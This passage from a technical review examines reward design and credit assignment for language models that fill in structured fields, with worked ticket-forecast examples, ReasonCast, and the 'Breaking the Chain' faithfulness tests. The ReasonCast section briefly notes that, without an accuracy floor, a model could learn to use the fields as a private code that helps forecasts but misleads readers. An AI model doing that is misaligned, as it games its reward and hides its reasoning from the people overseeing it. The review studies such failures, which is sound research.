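The result suggests that structure alone doesn't solve credit assignment. The fields allowed three decisions to be scored separately and gave the software known places from which to trace attention backwards. But the improvement came from crediting free-form text outside the schema, using links that are sometimes wrong. A second language model labelled which sentences concerned which components. For the untrained model's responses, 78% of AnchorCredit's links agreed with those labels, and AnchorCredit found 75% of the labelled links.

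The comparison has two limits. Each row comes from one training run, and the GRPO runs seem to differ from one another by several points. Li and colleagues also didn't train a model that fills in the fields without reasoning first. Such a model would make its whole decision in the field tokens, so giving those tokens separate credit might matter much more.

### Separate scales and separate blocks

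In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler method that keeps one advantage per response but standardises each reward across the group before adding the results. They point out that adding the rewards first can hide differences. If two responses face two pass-or-fail tests, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). GDPO doubles the advantages in the second case, where one response passed both tests.

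Normalizing each test's scores separately and then adding the results can also hide differences. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one test and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. The paper describes GDPO's advantages as non-zero, which is true of each test separately, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they also add up to zero.

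GDPO gives the four ticket actions advantages of −2.46, +2.15, +0.15 and +0.15, before a final rescaling that doesn't affect the signs. Responses 3 and 4 now have a small positive advantage, so training on this group makes the wrong direction slightly more likely.

In the product experiment, GDPO had a weight error of 26.23%, compared with 30.86% for GRPO and 25.12% for AnchorCredit, and it did this without tracing attention. But GDPO was worse than GRPO at estimating the fat, carbohydrate and protein in photographed meals, with an average error of 38.72% against 35.02%. AnchorCredit had the lowest error on that task, 33.05%.

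Pavlenko and colleagues give each block of text its own advantage. In their experiments, a model solves a mathematics problem in one block and rates its confidence from 0 to 1 in the next. The first block's advantage depends on whether the answer is correct. The reward for the second block is $-(q-c)^2$, where *q* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The second block needs a different standard of comparison because its score depends on the solution before it. A confidence of 0.6 earns −0.16 after a correct solution and −0.36 after a wrong one. If these are the only two responses in a group, their average is −0.26, and subtracting it gives the first response +0.10 and the second −0.10. Both responses state the same confidence, so the difference comes entirely from the solutions.

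The second block's score should be compared with the average score the model would get by rewriting that block after the same solution. To estimate this average, Pavlenko and colleagues had the model rewrite the confidence block 32 times for each solution, on 100 problems. Doing this throughout training would take too much compute, so they tested substitutes that need less. The best one compares a response only with others in its group whose solutions were also right, or also wrong. Training with it matched an earlier method that combines accuracy and confidence in one formula, and its main advantage was that nobody had to design such a formula.

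In the ticket example, this rule would compare sizes only between actions with the same direction. Response 1's wrong size would get −0.5 and Response 2's right size would get +0.5. Responses 3 and 4 would both get zero, so a right size attached to a wrong direction would get no credit. The drawback is that the groups become small, and a response alone in its group always gets zero because its score equals the group average.

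Blocks could also separate the reasoning by field. If a schema put a short reason before each value, software could match each reason to its field without tracing attention, although reasons for different fields might still overlap. Pavlenko and colleagues tested blocks for a solution and a confidence rating, not for the fields of a tool call.

### Adding or multiplying the parts of a tool call

Most tool-calling research splits the reward but not the advantage. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) gives a weight of 0.2 to valid format, 0.3 to the tool's name and 0.5 to the arguments. A partly correct call therefore receives some reward, but GRPO still applies one advantage to every token.

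A reward that adds up scores for separate parts of an action can rank a worse action above a better one. The ticket action has five arguments besides the tool's name. An action with only the direction wrong scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.90, even though it changes the forecast from 40 to 160. An action with the right direction, but a different name for the event and an end date one day early, scores only 0.80, even though its forecast is right on two of the three days.

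*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also adds up scores for the tool's name, the argument names, the argument values and the format. Values count only if the argument's name matches, and arguments count only if the tool matches. The paper introduces a different divisor in the advantage formula to stop rewards with a large numerical range from dominating it. The change multiplies all advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it can't correct a wrong sign on a particular field.

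The share of fully correct calls rose from 63.38% to 67.61% for one model, from 57.75% to 59.15% for a second and from 61.97% to 63.38% for a third. These gains are three, one and one extra correct calls out of 71. On API-Bank, a larger set of tests, the average gains were 1.1, 3.9 and 2.3 percentage points.

Multiplying the parts prevents a good score on one from making up for a failure on another. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, multiplies three scores: whether every tool name is real (0 or 1), the share of required tools that the model called, and the accuracy of the arguments. An invented tool name therefore reduces the product to zero, however accurate the arguments are. Liu trained a 14-billion-parameter model for a financial advisory service and tested versions of the reward on 500 queries:

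| Reward | Tool errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied parts | 15% | 88% |
| Added parts | 22% | 80% |
| All or nothing | 21% | 82% |

Adding up rewards for the separate parts did no better than a single reward for complete success, so partial credit isn't useful in itself. The comparison is imperfect because the all-or-nothing version also lacked the other versions' separate rewards for efficiency and following regulations. Liu doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. Laskar and colleagues built an all-or-nothing option into their code but report no results for it.

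When every field score is 0 or 1, multiplying the scores gives the same result as all-or-nothing scoring. The four ticket actions would then earn 0, 1, 0 and 0, and their advantages would be −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 and −0.58. This penalizes the wrong directions in Responses 3 and 4, but it also penalizes the correct sizes and dates in those responses.

Laskar and colleagues also found that supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce correct calls, often works better than reinforcement learning. They tested each method and a combination of the two on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. When the training and test data came from the same collection, supervised training was best in 15 of 18 settings. When the collections differed, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, was best in 29 of 54, though its average lead over supervised training was less than one percentage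 point. Supervised training avoids much of the credit problem because the correct call gives a target for every token. Reinforcement learning can also be used when only the outcome is recorded and not the correct fields, as with past sales.

### Scoring fields in order

A reward can also count a field only after more basic fields pass. *DARS* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in an image editor. A language model writes a plan with four fields: what to change, what to preserve, the overall aim and tips for carrying out the edit. An image generator then follows the plan. The generator isn't a numerical tool and the fields hold free text, but the credit problem is similar because a bad picture doesn't show which part of the plan caused it.

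A judging model scores each field by answering yes-or-no questions about the plan and the finished picture. A field's score counts only if all earlier fields reach a threshold. The update then adjusts the plan's advantage for each field, multiplying it by the field's score if it is positive and by one minus that score if it is negative. High-scoring fields therefore receive most of the credit when the advantage is positive, and low-scoring fields receive most of the penalty when it is negative.

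If the fields were ordered direction, size, timing and weighted equally, the four ticket actions would earn 1, 3, 0 and 0. Their advantages would be 0, +1.63, −0.82 and −0.82. In Responses 3 and 4, the wrong direction would get the full −0.82, and the size and dates would get zero. This would correct the error that GRPO missed. Response 1's wrong size would go unpunished because its advantage is 0.

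On RISE-Bench, a test of edits that require reasoning, this ordered reward scored 27.50, a weighted sum 26.31 and a plain average of the four fields 24.92. A planner that wrote free-form text, trained with the same models, data, judge and number of samples, beat the plain average with 25.70. It also beat a version of the structured system without the rule for dividing updates between the planner and the generator, which scored 20.05. The full system's lead over free text therefore depended on how training used the fields. In a separate comparison of plan formats, free-form text scored 23.94. Cao and colleagues report single scores, with no estimate of how much they would vary if the training were repeated.

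### When one field's value depends on another

All the ticket calculations so far assume that each field is either right or wrong on its own. The effect on the forecast is less tidy. With an original forecast of 100 tickets and a true value of 40, changing the size has opposite effects for the two directions:

| Direction | Size 10% | Size 60% | Effect of the larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Forecast 90, error 50 | Forecast 40, error 0 | Error falls by 50 |
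| Up | Forecast 110, error 70 | Forecast 160, error 120 | Error rises by 50 |

If the sampled actions are split evenly between the two directions, the larger size has an average effect of zero on the error, even though it changes the error by 50 in every case. A method that ignored direction would therefore miss the effect of size. The blame for writing "up" also depends on the size, because "up" adds 20 to the error when the size is 10% and 120 when it is 60%.

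A size of 60% is correct only when the direction is "down". A reward that gives a point for matching 60% would reinforce that size in Responses 3 and 4, where it makes the forecasts worse. The size may become useful if later updates correct the direction, but until then training raises the score for the size field at the expense of the forecast.

### Rerunning the tool with one field changed

Running the tool again with only one field changed measures that field's contribution more directly. Suppose the action is "up 60%", with an error of 120. Changing only the direction to "down" reduces the error to 0, so the direction accounts for 120. Changing only the size to 10% reduces the error to 70, so the size accounts for 50. Training could use these differences in place of field scores, as long as the true value is known.

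Zhang states that for such a comparison to identify the effect of an action, both runs must start from the same state, both actions must be possible there, and everything after the change must follow the same rules. Averaged over enough pairs, the difference in reward is then an unbiased measure of the effect. An exact forecasting tool meets these conditions easily, because the original forecast and the fields determine the result. If a tool has hidden randomness, repeating identical runs shows how much of the difference in reward is noise.

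Logs of past actions can't always replace a rerun. Zhang constructs two situations that produce identical records of text, actions and rewards, even though the same action helps in one and harms in the other. This can happen when a log leaves out something that influenced both the model's choice and the result. A rerun that restores the complete starting state avoids this problem, but it may be impossible after an agent has sent an email or changed a live database.

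The measured credit also depends on which alternative a value is compared with. When the direction is "down", a size of 60% is 50 tickets better than a size of 10%, but only 10 tickets better than a size of 50%. A training procedure therefore has to choose which values to compare against, for example by sampling them from the model.

The effects of changing each field alone may not add up to the effect of changing them together. In the "up 60%" action, changing only the direction reduces the error by 120 and changing only the size reduces it by 50, a total of 170. But changing both, to "down 10%", reduces the error by only 70, from 120 to 50. Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by averaging each field's effect over every order of making the changes. Starting from "down 10%", changing the direction first adds 20 to the error, and changing it second adds 120, for an average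 of 70. Changing the size adds 50 in one order and removes 50 in the other, for an average of zero, so the method attributes the full difference of 70 to the direction.

After changing a field such as direction, software can keep the later fields fixed or have the model rewrite them. Keeping them fixed requires only another tool run, but it may test a combination that the model would almost never write. Having the model rewrite them includes the direction's influence on its choice of size, but requires more text generation. Zhang's analysis treats the two resulting effects as different quantities, so a study has to state which one it measures.

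The time needed to test alternatives depends mostly on the tool. Li and colleagues used 256 responses in each update, so testing one alternative for each of three fields would require 768 extra tool runs per update. Those runs would take little time for a percentage calculation, but more than two hours for a solver that takes ten seconds per run, if they took place one after another. If each field can either keep its original value or take one alternative, testing every combination requires seven extra runs per response with three fields and 127 with seven fields.

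Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, avoid reruns by comparing actions the model has already sampled. They train a model to use a computer's command line. Software parses each command into its grammatical parts, groups commands with a similar structure, and compares the final rewards of the runs that contain them. The same approach could compare ticket actions that share a direction but differ in size, although the actions in a group may also differ in other ways that affect the reward.

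Field-swap reruns measure how a field's value affects the forecast, but not which sentences led the model to write that value. If a model reasons before it fills in the fields, the AnchorCredit ablation suggests that credit from these reruns would also have to be applied to the reasoning to make much difference. None of the experiments above trained a model with field-swap credit from a numerical tool, so its benefit over methods that need less compute is unknown.

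## Can a person steer the result by changing a field?

An analyst using an exact tool, such as the one in Liao and colleagues' Trip.com system, knows the effect of an edit in advance. For example, reducing the size in the ticket action from 60 to 25 raises the forecast from 40 to 75. If the coupling is learned, someone has to measure the effect, which can differ between products or weeks.

The most detailed example of learned coupling is ReasonCast, the demand forecaster that Yang and colleagues built at Alibaba. The evidence that its fields improve forecasts of unusual weeks is fairly good, but there is much less evidence that an analyst could change a field and get the intended forecast.

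### The fields in ReasonCast

ReasonCast forecasts the next seven days of sales for each product category. A language-model agent receives the event calendar, the forecast that Chronos-2 makes from past sales alone, and the entropy of that forecast, which measures its uncertainty. The agent takes one of three routes. "Skip" keeps the Chronos-2 forecast. "Basic" fills in the fields from the information the agent already has, and "tool" fills them in after retrieving more evidence or computing statistics from past sales. The agent can't choose "skip" for holidays or the largest sales events.

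The language model, Qwen3-32B, fills in these fields. The example is a forecast of laptop sales for 7 to 13 March, with a Women's Day promotion on the second day:

| Field | Permitted values | Laptop example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Related or unrelated | Related |
| Main event | A name, or none | Women's Day |
| Direction | Five steps from large decrease to large increase | Small increase |
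| Shape | Increasing, decreasing, rise–fall, fall–rise or flat | Rise–fall |
| Amplitude | Average of the coming week ÷ average of the past week | 1.2 |
| Peak | Best day of the coming week ÷ average of the past week | 1.4 |
| Narrative | A short text | A peak on 8 March, then a return to the recent level |

The amplitude measures the coming week's sales relative to recent sales, not the original forecast. If Chronos-2 already predicts sales 15% above the recent level, an amplitude of 1.2 means raising the forecast by about 4%, not 20%.

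### From the fields to the forecast

ReasonCast splits Chronos-2's internal vectors for the coming days into a component meant to carry the effects of events and a remainder. Only the event component looks up information in the vectors that the text encoder makes from the fields and the narrative, which produces a correction, $\Delta H$. The forecast then changes in two steps:

$$\tilde{H} = H + m\,\alpha\,g\,\Delta H \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = \hat{y}_{\text{add}} \times e^{\,m\,\beta\,g\,\rho}$$

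Here *H* is Chronos-2's original vectors, and $\hat{y}_{\text{add}}$ is the forecast that Chronos-2 decodes from the corrected vectors. This additive step suits changes in the shape of the week. The multiplicative step handles large changes in level, using a bounded signal $\rho$ that the network computes. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the overall scale of the two corrections, *g* is the gate, and *m* is 1 if there are fields to apply and 0 if the agent skipped.

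When *m* is 0, the correction to *H* disappears and the exponential equals 1, so the result is the original forecast. Switching to "skip" is therefore the only edit whose result an analyst can know in advance.

Neither formula contains the amplitude itself. As an invented example, suppose the network turns an amplitude of 0.4 into $\beta g \rho = -0.916$ and the additive correction is zero. The multiplier is then 0.4, and 100 tickets become 40. If the gate is half as large for another product, the same field gives a multiplier of $e^{-0.458} = 0.63$, and 100 tickets become 63.

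Yang and colleagues found that ReasonCast made larger corrections when the original forecast was more uncertain. An analyst's edit would probably have the least effect where Chronos-2's forecast has low uncertainty, which is unhelpful if the uncertainty is low because the model wasn't given information about a holiday.

### Training the model to fill in useful fields

Training had three stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote example answers, and software discarded those whose direction, amplitude and peak contradicted one another. Qwen3-32B then learned the schema by imitating shortened versions of 4,590 of the remaining answers.

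The next stage used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to reward fields that matched targets derived by software for the forecast period. The reward was a weighted sum of the field scores, with weights of 0.2 each for direction and shape and 0.3 each for amplitude and peak.

The researchers then had this model write fields for the forecaster's training data, trained the coupling on them, and froze the forecaster. In the last stage, the reward rose if a new set of fields gave the frozen forecaster a smaller error than the previous stage's fields had. There was a penalty if the error exceeded that of the text-free forecast by more than 5%, and a small penalty for using tools. The fields also had to meet a minimum accuracy score. Without that rule, the model could learn to use them as a private code that improves forecasts but misleads anyone who reads it.

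| After this stage | Readable output | Error in event periods | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 91.36% | 20.52% | 23.59% |
| Learning the schema | 100% | 19.48% | 16.20% |
| Reward on each field | 100% | 19.16% | 16.03% |
| Reward for better forecasts | 100% | 18.96% | 15.08% |

The error is the sum of all absolute errors as a percentage of total sales. A case counts as worse if the same forecaster had a larger error with the fields than without text. Learning the schema accounted for two-thirds of the reduction in error and most of the reduction in worse cases. The model was also imitating a stronger model's judgements about events, so the gain didn't come only from learning the format. Even after all three stages, the fields made roughly one forecast in seven worse.

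The fields remained quite inaccurate, with the average error in the logarithm of the amplitude falling only from 0.44 to 0.38. If these are natural logarithms, a typical amplitude was still wrong by a factor of about 1.46. The forecasts could improve anyway because the coupling had learned from the model's own fields, including their usual mistakes. If the model tends to write 1.5 where 1.2 is right, the coupling may learn to treat 1.5 as 1.2. An analyst who corrected the field to 1.2 could then get a forecast that is too low. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but an exact tool doesn't have this risk.

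### Event weeks and ordinary weeks

In categories whose sales react strongly to holidays, ReasonCast had an error of 39.10%, compared with 42.39% for the best alternative, a fine-tuned Chronos-2 without text. In categories that react to the largest sales events, the figures were 20.89% and 22.14%. On M5, a public collection of retail sales, they were 32.63% and 33.10%.

Much of the holiday result comes from a single week. ReasonCast's error for all categories, as an unweighted average over ten test weeks, was 21.06%, compared with 25.59% for a Chronos-2 fine-tuned with additional inputs such as event and price data. In the week starting on 12 February 2026, just before the Spring Festival, ReasonCast's error was 83.85% and the other model's was 116.26%. Without that week, the averages are 14.08% and 15.51%, and ReasonCast's lead falls from 4.53 percentage points to 1.43.

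On two weeks of stable sales, using the fields in every case raised the error from 7.91% to 9.59%. When the agent could choose its route, it left the forecast unchanged, so the error stayed at 7.91%. Text may not have caused all of the increase to 9.59%. With the additive correction removed, the error was 8.85%, the same as for the fine-tuned Chronos-2 with additional inputs. This suggests that fine-tuning had already added 0.94 points before the fields added 0.74.

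Removing the multiplicative correction raised the error by 5.19 points in the holiday-sensitive categories but made no difference in the largest sales events. So an analyst who raised the amplitude for a November sale would probably have to rely on the additive correction, which can't change the overall level as much.

### Inverting every field at once

An intervention changes an intermediate step while holding the input fixed. Researchers also apply this method to checklists and reasoning traces. Yang and colleagues inverted all six fields and the narrative in ReasonCast, keeping the sales history and trained model the same. The error rose in 13 of 15 test weeks. The average increase was 2.67 percentage points and the median was 0.76.

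The week of 12 February again dominates the average, with an increase of 25.33 points compared with an average of about 1.05 over the other 14 weeks. In the week starting 11 November, the date of China's largest online sale, the inverted fields gave a slightly smaller error than the correct ones (13.62% against 13.76%).

The result shows that the forecaster responds to the content of its text and not just to the presence of text. It does not show that changing a single field steers the forecast, because everything changed together and the whole effect could come from the amplitude, the direction or the narrative. The narrative is a particular concern because it is free text and passes through the same encoder as the fields. A version of ReasonCast that did not use any of the six fields and relied only on the narrative could produce the same table.

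The test also measured the forecast's error, not how far the forecast moved. Suppose true sales are 100 and inverting the fields moves a forecast from 90 to 110. The forecast has moved by 20, but its error is still 10. The small changes in error in some weeks could therefore hide large movements in the forecast. They could equally mean that the gate had nearly closed.

If the gate did limit the damage from bad fields, it would also weaken some of an analyst's good corrections, since it cannot distinguish a model's error from a person's knowledge. For example, inverting the direction in the ticket action moves the forecast from 40 to 160, which is a large error if the inversion is a mistake but the correction needed if the original direction was wrong.

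The paper's appendices report results for every test week but include no experiment that edits a single field. They also don't compare the fields with a free-form rationale that carries the same information through the same encoder. ReasonCast beats two other forecasters that use text, Time-LLM and VoT, but those differ from it in much more than the format of the text.

Changing a single field would also give the forecaster an input unlike any of its training examples. If an analyst changes the laptop forecast's direction to "small decrease", the amplitude still specifies a rise of 20% and the narrative still describes a peak. Filters removed such contradictions from the training data. To make the input resemble the training examples, the analyst would have to change several fields and rewrite the narrative.

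### Changing one field at a time

Single-field edits do exist for another learned system, *CTRL* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to correct a conventional forecaster. One model handles the trend and another handles seasonal patterns, and each fills in four numerical fields: scale, bias, gate and confidence. A third describes irregular movements in free text, which a small network reduces to 32 numbers. A decoder with about 400,000 trained weights uses all these numbers to compute a correction to the forecast.

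On 100 stretches of data from electricity transformers, the researchers moved each field across its full permitted range while holding the others fixed. They recorded the largest average change in the correction:

| What changed | Change in the correction |
|---|---|
| Free text removed | 0.032 |
| Trend bias | 0.009 |
| Trend confidence | 0.006 |
| Trend scale or trend gate | 0.005 |
| Seasonal scale, gate or confidence | 0.001 |
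| Seasonal bias | 0.000 |

Forecasts on this dataset are typically off by 0.35 to 0.4, so even the most influential field has little effect by comparison. A person could move the seasonal bias from −1 to 1 and see no change to three decimal places. The field has a name, a range and a documented meaning, and it would still pass every format check.

The free text had more influence, but apparently not because of its meaning. Replacing it with a description of calm conditions changed the correction by 0.0004, a description of a crisis changed it by 0.0010, and random unrelated words changed it by 0.0074. Calm and crisis should require different corrections, so these results fit better with a decoder that reacts to whether text is present than with Kim and colleagues' conclusion that it uses the text's meaning.

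The training procedure is a likely cause. To reduce calls to the language model, all training samples for a dataset shared the same field values, so the decoder could not learn what changing a field should do. This is a fault of one design, and a system trained on varied fields, as ReasonCast was, may respond much more strongly.

Varied training data don't fully solve the problem, because a historical record contains only one action for each situation. If a shop cut a price by 10%, the record shows what happened next but not what a cut of 30% would have done. Ni, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *TimeWorld*, studied this with forecasters that take a planned action, described in words, as input. They had a language model write alternatives to each recorded action, changing either its type or only its intensity, and compared the forecaster's internal responses. With ordinary training, the forecaster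 barely distinguished between different types of action. The similarity between an action and the response to it was 0.0293, and the similarity to the response for a different type of action was 0.0271.

Adding a training objective that pushes these responses apart raised the figures to 0.1077 and 0.0533 and reduced forecast errors. But the similarities compare internal vectors, not forecasts. For intensity, the objective only requires similar intensities to produce similar responses. It doesn't specify which way the forecast should move, so a forecaster could satisfy it and still predict lower sales for a deeper discount.

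Ni and colleagues also argue against fixed schemas because they have no natural place for an offer such as "buy one, get one free" or for a discount that a shop phases out gradually. In their tests, TimesFM 3.0 made smaller errors with a text description of the action than with structured inputs. But most of those descriptions came from fixed templates filled with recorded values, so the tests compare two ways of feeding in a record, not a language model's fields with its free-form reasoning.

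In the worst case, the text has no influence on the forecast. *Does Text Actually Help?* (2026) found forecasters whose text component produced nearly the same output regardless of the text, a failure it calls text collapse. The paper attributes this to the close relationship between past and future values, which lets a forecaster do well in training while ignoring the text. An analyst who saw a valid field next to a plausible forecast could not tell that the two were unconnected without changing the field and running the forecaster again.

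*Expert-Guided Forecast Editing for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) works around the problem by leaving the forecaster frozen and revising its forecast using an expert's answers to a few questions.

### Choosing among the forecaster's own predictions

A language model can also influence a forecast without giving the forecaster any new numbers. In *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an unmodified forecaster proposes possible futures and a language model selects among them. Neither model needs further training.

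The method divides the forecast period into up to eight blocks. For each block, the forecaster generates eight possible continuations. The language model labels the text as relevant or irrelevant to that block and, if it is relevant, ranks the continuations. The ranking sets how often a search procedure explores each one, with initial weights of about 63% for the top choice and 23% for the next. The language model scores each complete forecast from 0 to 9, and the scores guide where the search goes next. This process repeats 64 times.

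The relevance flag, the ranking and the score make up a very small structured action. If the flag is "no", the search ignores the language model for that block and picks a continuation at random. With Chronos as the forecaster, answering "no" for every block amounts to ordinary sampling. This resembles the skip route in ReasonCast, but it preserves the distribution of forecasts instead of one exact forecast. A person could change the flag or the ranking, although the later scores might override a new ranking. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test such edits.

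The selection step can only choose from the continuations the forecaster proposes. If all eight continuations for the holiday lie between 85 and 115 tickets, no ranking will produce 40. This restriction also limits the damage from bad text. Mixing misleading sentences from other tasks into the text raised the error by about 2%, compared with 20% when a language model wrote the forecast directly and 29% when it reasoned in words first.

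Context-is-Key is a collection of 71 forecasting tasks in which the text contains essential information. On these tasks, the planner with TimesFM had an error score between 0.245 and 0.251, depending on which of four language models it used. This was a small but consistent improvement over TimesFM alone, which scored 0.254. Direct prompting scored between 0.267 and 0.784. Prompting with written reasoning scored between 0.220 and 0.593, and its best result, with Qwen2.5-7B, was clearly better than any of the planner's. When the text spells out what will happen, a capable model that writes its own numbers can beat one that can only choose structured actions.

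The planner's largest gain was a reduction of about 60% in squared error on another benchmark, Time-MMD, with Chronos. This comparison overstates the planner's benefit, because Chronos alone supplied one random sample per forecast, whereas the planner had 64 to choose from and favoured those near the middle. Choosing a central forecast reduces the error even without any text. With Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 64 complete forecasts with the same preference for the middle but no search already reduced the error from 1.883 to 0.754, and the full planner reached 0.744.

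### Letting the language model write the numbers

PostTime, a training method from researchers at Georgia Tech and Google, instead has the language model write the revised forecast. In *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the model the past values, the text and a forecast from TimesFM-2.5. The model reasons in free text and then writes all 12 values. It sends nothing back to the forecaster, so there are no fields and no coupling.

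Without training, the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-4B made TimesFM-2.5's forecasts worse on average when it revised them. The revisions raised the error from 0.788 to 0.877, on a scale where 1 is the error of a simple forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle. Seeing the TimesFM forecast still helped Gemma greatly, since its error was 1.486 when it forecast directly.

The training resembles ReasonCast's in rewarding improvement over a numerical forecaster. A larger model wrote five revisions of each training example, and Gemma learned to imitate up to three that reduced the error. For the examples where none did, it learned to leave the forecast unchanged. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward, limited to between 0 and 1:

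$$R = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{error of the revision}}{\text{error of the original forecast}}\right)$$

An unchanged forecast earns 0.5, and a revision that halves the error earns 0.75. A reward for accuracy alone often gave several revisions of a difficult forecast nearly identical scores, which provided little training signal.

The error was 0.739 after imitation and 0.738 after reinforcement learning. On 11 variables absent from the training data, it fell from 0.777 for TimesFM to 0.772 after imitation and 0.746 after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning helped mainly on unfamiliar data. Averaging TimesFM's forecast with one from Gemini-3.1-Pro did about as well on the unfamiliar variables, at 0.742, but was worse than TimesFM alone on the familiar ones. The trained model left about one forecast in five unchanged.

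PostTime shows that a language model can improve a strong forecast without any structured action, but it lacks a convenient place to intervene. An analyst can overwrite the 12 values. Editing the reasoning, as with any free-form rationale, has no effect until the model writes the numbers again, and even then the new numbers may not follow the edit. Liu and colleagues didn't test such edits. Nobody has compared PostTime and ReasonCast on the same data, so their results don't show whether free text or fields produce better forecasts.

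### Does the language model add anything?

A common objection to all of these systems is that forecasters work just as well without the language model. This finding comes from *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024), and the survey by Xu and colleagues repeats it. Tan, Merrill and colleagues made three simplified versions of each of three well-known forecasters, OneFitsAll, Time-LLM and CALF. One version had no language model, and the other two replaced it with a single small network layer or block that had no pretraining.

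Across 13 datasets and two measures of error, a simplified version beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. These counts slightly understate how well the language models did, because each original was compared with three alternatives. If all four versions were equally good, the original would come first in about a quarter of the comparisons, or 6.5 of 26. OneFitsAll came first in 7. The language model seems to have made no difference in that system, while in Time-LLM it did some harm. Replacing the pretrained weights with random ones didn't affect accuracy either, so what the models had learned from text didn't help.

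All three forecasters pass the number series through the language model's layers and convert the output into a forecast. The language model isn't told about a coming holiday and doesn't fill in any fields. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly and suggest keeping language models for applications that require reasoning about text. The objection therefore applies to designs that use a language model as a numerical forecaster. It doesn't directly apply to the Trip.com system, ReasonCast or the planner, in which a separate tool produces the numbers and the language model contributes information the tool lacks. PostTime is an intermediate case, because its language model writes the final values but starts from another model's forecast and has text to work with.

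For structured actions, the equivalent experiment is to keep the fields but have something simpler than a language model fill them in. Kim and colleagues used a small trained network, and its squared errors were 3.13% and 4.42% higher than the language models' on two datasets. This favours the language models, but it is hard to tell why, because individual fields had a weak effect in the same system.

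ReasonCast would be a better test. When sales from the same event last year are available, ReasonCast prompts the language model to divide last year's average and peak by the current sales level to estimate the amplitude and peak. A short script could do that division and look up the event in a calendar. Yang and colleagues don't report a version that uses such a script, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement in holiday weeks requires a language model and how much comes from giving Chronos-2 last year's numbers in a form it can use.

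## Does the result depend on the structured step, or can the model bypass it?

An exact tool has to use the fields it receives, but a learned tool such as ReasonCast can partly ignore them, and so can a language model. In many systems, the model fills in a structure such as a checklist and then writes the final answer itself, with the original input still in its context. If it can work out the answer from the input, the structure may not affect the answer. In that case, a person can't correct the answer by correcting the structure.

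### Agreement without dependence

Suppose a model reads a claim with some evidence, fills in a checklist and gives a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". The checklist points to the right verdict for 80% of claims. The model works out its verdict without using the checklist and is also right for 80%. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the checklist and verdict are both right for 64% of claims and both wrong for 4%, so they agree on 68% although neither affects the other. If both sets of errors come from the same misreadings of the evidence, they could agree every time.

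Editing the structure can show whether the answer depends on it or merely agrees with it. The answer should change to match the edit if it depends on the structure, and stay the same if it comes straight from the input. Yang and colleagues intervened on a forecaster by inverting the ReasonCast fields, but they could not calculate what the new forecast should be. The test is more precise when a fixed rule turns the structure into the answer, because each edit then has one correct result.

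### Breaking the Chain

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this test on four tasks with such a rule:

| Task | Structure | Rule | Edit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric of 6–8 true-or-false items | Count the true items | Flip items | 1,233 |
| Fact-checking claims | Yes-or-no answers to 1–7 questions | Derive the verdict | Flip answers | 178 |
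| Checking statements against tables | A query | Run the query | Swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
| Predicting a program's output | A trace of its variables over 3–15 steps | Finish the calculation | Change one value | 788 |

The twelve open models, from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, had between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. Each model first wrote a structure and an answer. Software then placed an edited structure at the start of the model's reply, followed by words such as "Final grade", and the model completed the answer.

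When the model's own structure was wrong, a correcting edit replaced it with the right one, and when the structure was right, a counterfactual edit put an error into it.

Two formulas measure the results:

$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i) = y_i\big]$$

$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ C(m_i^\star) = y_i^\star\big]$$

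Here $m_i$ is the structure the model wrote for example *i*, $y_i$ is its answer, and *C* is the fixed rule. Stars mark the edited structure and the new answer. The bold **1** equals one when the bracketed condition holds and zero otherwise. $F_{\text{ID}}$ is the share of examples in which the answer matches the model's own structure, and $F_{\text{Strong}}$ is the share in which it matches both before and after the edit. Their difference is the share in which the model followed its own structure but not the edited one.

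### Grading two students

One chemistry question asks why removing silicon's fifth electron takes so much more energy than removing its third or fourth. For one student's answer, Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed the item about correctly relating potential energy to ionisation energy from true to false, and the model gave a 6. This example counts towards both $F_{\text{ID}}$ and $F_{\text{Strong}}$.

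For a second student, the correct rubric had two true items, but the model marked four as true and gave a 6. After the researchers replaced its rubric with the correct one, it gave a 2. The model's original rubric supports a 4, although the paper says it supports the 6 and presents the example as a successful correction. The model followed the edit, but the example fails $F_{\text{Strong}}$ because the original grade didn't match the original rubric.

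### How often the answer followed the edit

These are the averages over all twelve models:

| Task | Matches before the edit | Matches after the edit | Matches both times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Program output | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Tables | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

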